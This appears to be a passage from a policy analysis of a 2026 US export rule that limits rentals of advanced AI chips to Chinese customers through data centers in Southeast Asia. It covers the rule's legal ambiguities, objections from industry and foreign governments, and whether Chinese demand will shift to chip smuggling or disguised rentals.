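The November rule also contains assertions about data center rentals that began before it. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". An operator that bought chips for Chinese customers in 2024 or 2025 needs to know whether it only has to get a license now or may already have broken the law.

Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions and to the new rule itself. BIS would hardly have needed to create a license requirement for large rentals if one had already existed.

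The government could rely on the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, which dates to November 2023 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). Crowell &amp; Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the requirement as covering chips "destined for" a company with Chinese headquarters. If an operator bought 10,000 chips for a building that one Chinese company had reserved in full, officials could argue that the chips were destined for that company, even though the operator kept ownership. The argument would be much weaker if a cloud company bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese customer.

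BIS restated the 2023 requirement in guidance dated May 31, 2026. The guidance treated "bona fide data center operators" separately if they followed the regulations, which left room to argue over which operators were bona fide.

The dispute makes the February deadline awkward for operators. An operator that applies for a license has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and may be handing over evidence about its past dealings with them. Some operators will probably decide it is safer to end the contracts.

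### Objections from industry and governments

One complaint concerns how the government wrote the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment. The rule is already in force, though comments are open until January 19, 2027. More unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this before.

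A practical reason for acting without notice is that Chinese companies could have signed long contracts and operators could have stocked up on chips if BIS had proposed the rule and waited a year. BIS gave the same reason for refusing a six-month delay in 2022.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of that business may still go ahead under licenses or with other customers. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out the day after the announcement that the rule was still interim. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider submitting comments on the figure of 12 million TPP and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

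Singapore's government defended the country as "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law. It said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington. According to Ang, Indonesia was also reviewing the rule and asking its industry how it would affect investment. Malaysia had begun checking whether imported chips had left the country. A Thai vice minister was the most accommodating and promised to scrutinize data centers more closely.

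These governments have reason to reply cautiously. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The five countries would also find it hard to argue that diversion is rare there, since most of the large smuggling cases involve Southeast Asian companies. They have a stronger case against the exception for American companies, which gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a local operator with an equally clean record.

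China's government has objected to chip controls since 2022, arguing that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. The objection has more force against the rental limit than against a ban on shipping chips to China, because a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer can sign a contract that is lawful in both countries and still need permission from Washington. The United States responds that the chips exist only because of American technology, and that buyers accept the conditions when they buy them. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

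Another objection is that the United States loses some control it had when the chips were rented. An operator can cut off a rented chip in minutes, and an American official can ask who is using it. Neither is possible with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. But a customer who is cut off keeps any model it has already trained. A 10-gigabit link can carry the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model to China in less than half an hour.

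### Will the demand return to smugglers?

The October 2023 rule probably sent many buyers to smugglers by removing a good legal alternative. The rental limit removes a larger one. If a tenth of the estimated 1.03 million rented H100e became demand for smuggled chips, that would be 103,000 H100e, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in all of 2025. If a quarter did, the added demand would be more than half of that 2025 estimate.

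Smuggling was already extensive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, concludes from its data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about a million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. It also finds that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. The gap also includes ordinary servers. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines.

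Unlike the 2023 rule, the November rule makes smuggling harder as well as making smuggled chips more desirable. A shell company in Malaysia now needs a license for its first H100, so a smuggler has to deceive BIS as well as the seller, or buy from someone who already has chips. In the profit formula, the resale price rises, but so do the purchase price, the cost of cover and the chance of prosecution.

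The first effects on supply were large. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Smugglers who rely on new servers from the region will have much less to divert while the disruption lasts.

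Used chips are the bigger danger in the short run. Data center operators that signed Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The chips are already in Southeast Asia, their owners need money, and the November asking price in China was five to six times the US price. A sale inside Malaysia now needs a license, but an owner facing bankruptcy may not check the buyer carefully. If operators sold only 5% of the estimated rented capacity to smugglers, that would add about 50,000 H100e, more than the Financial Times found on sale in the three months after the H20 ban.

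Prices do not yet show how much demand has moved. The asking price for a B300 server rose from about $2.5 million in October to as much as $3.4 million in November, but it had been climbing since April, and the rule took effect only in the second half of the month.

Chinese companies also have alternatives to smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run models abroad. This would help them stay within the limit, because a company can spread its users over many small, separate data centers much more easily than it can spread a training run. It would also concentrate demand for smuggled chips among developers who need large clusters, since domestic chips are a poor substitute for smuggled ones in training.

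Disguised rentals may be even more attractive than smuggling. A Chinese company can set up a shell company in Singapore for a few thousand dollars and rent through it, without having to truck hardware, file customs forms or trust a broker who might keep the money. If the operator finds out, the company loses its access but no hardware. BIS expects operators to check who owns and controls their customers, but server sellers had the same duty when they approved Megaspeed.

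Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, because chips that never leave the country are not exports. Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, not only over the chips.
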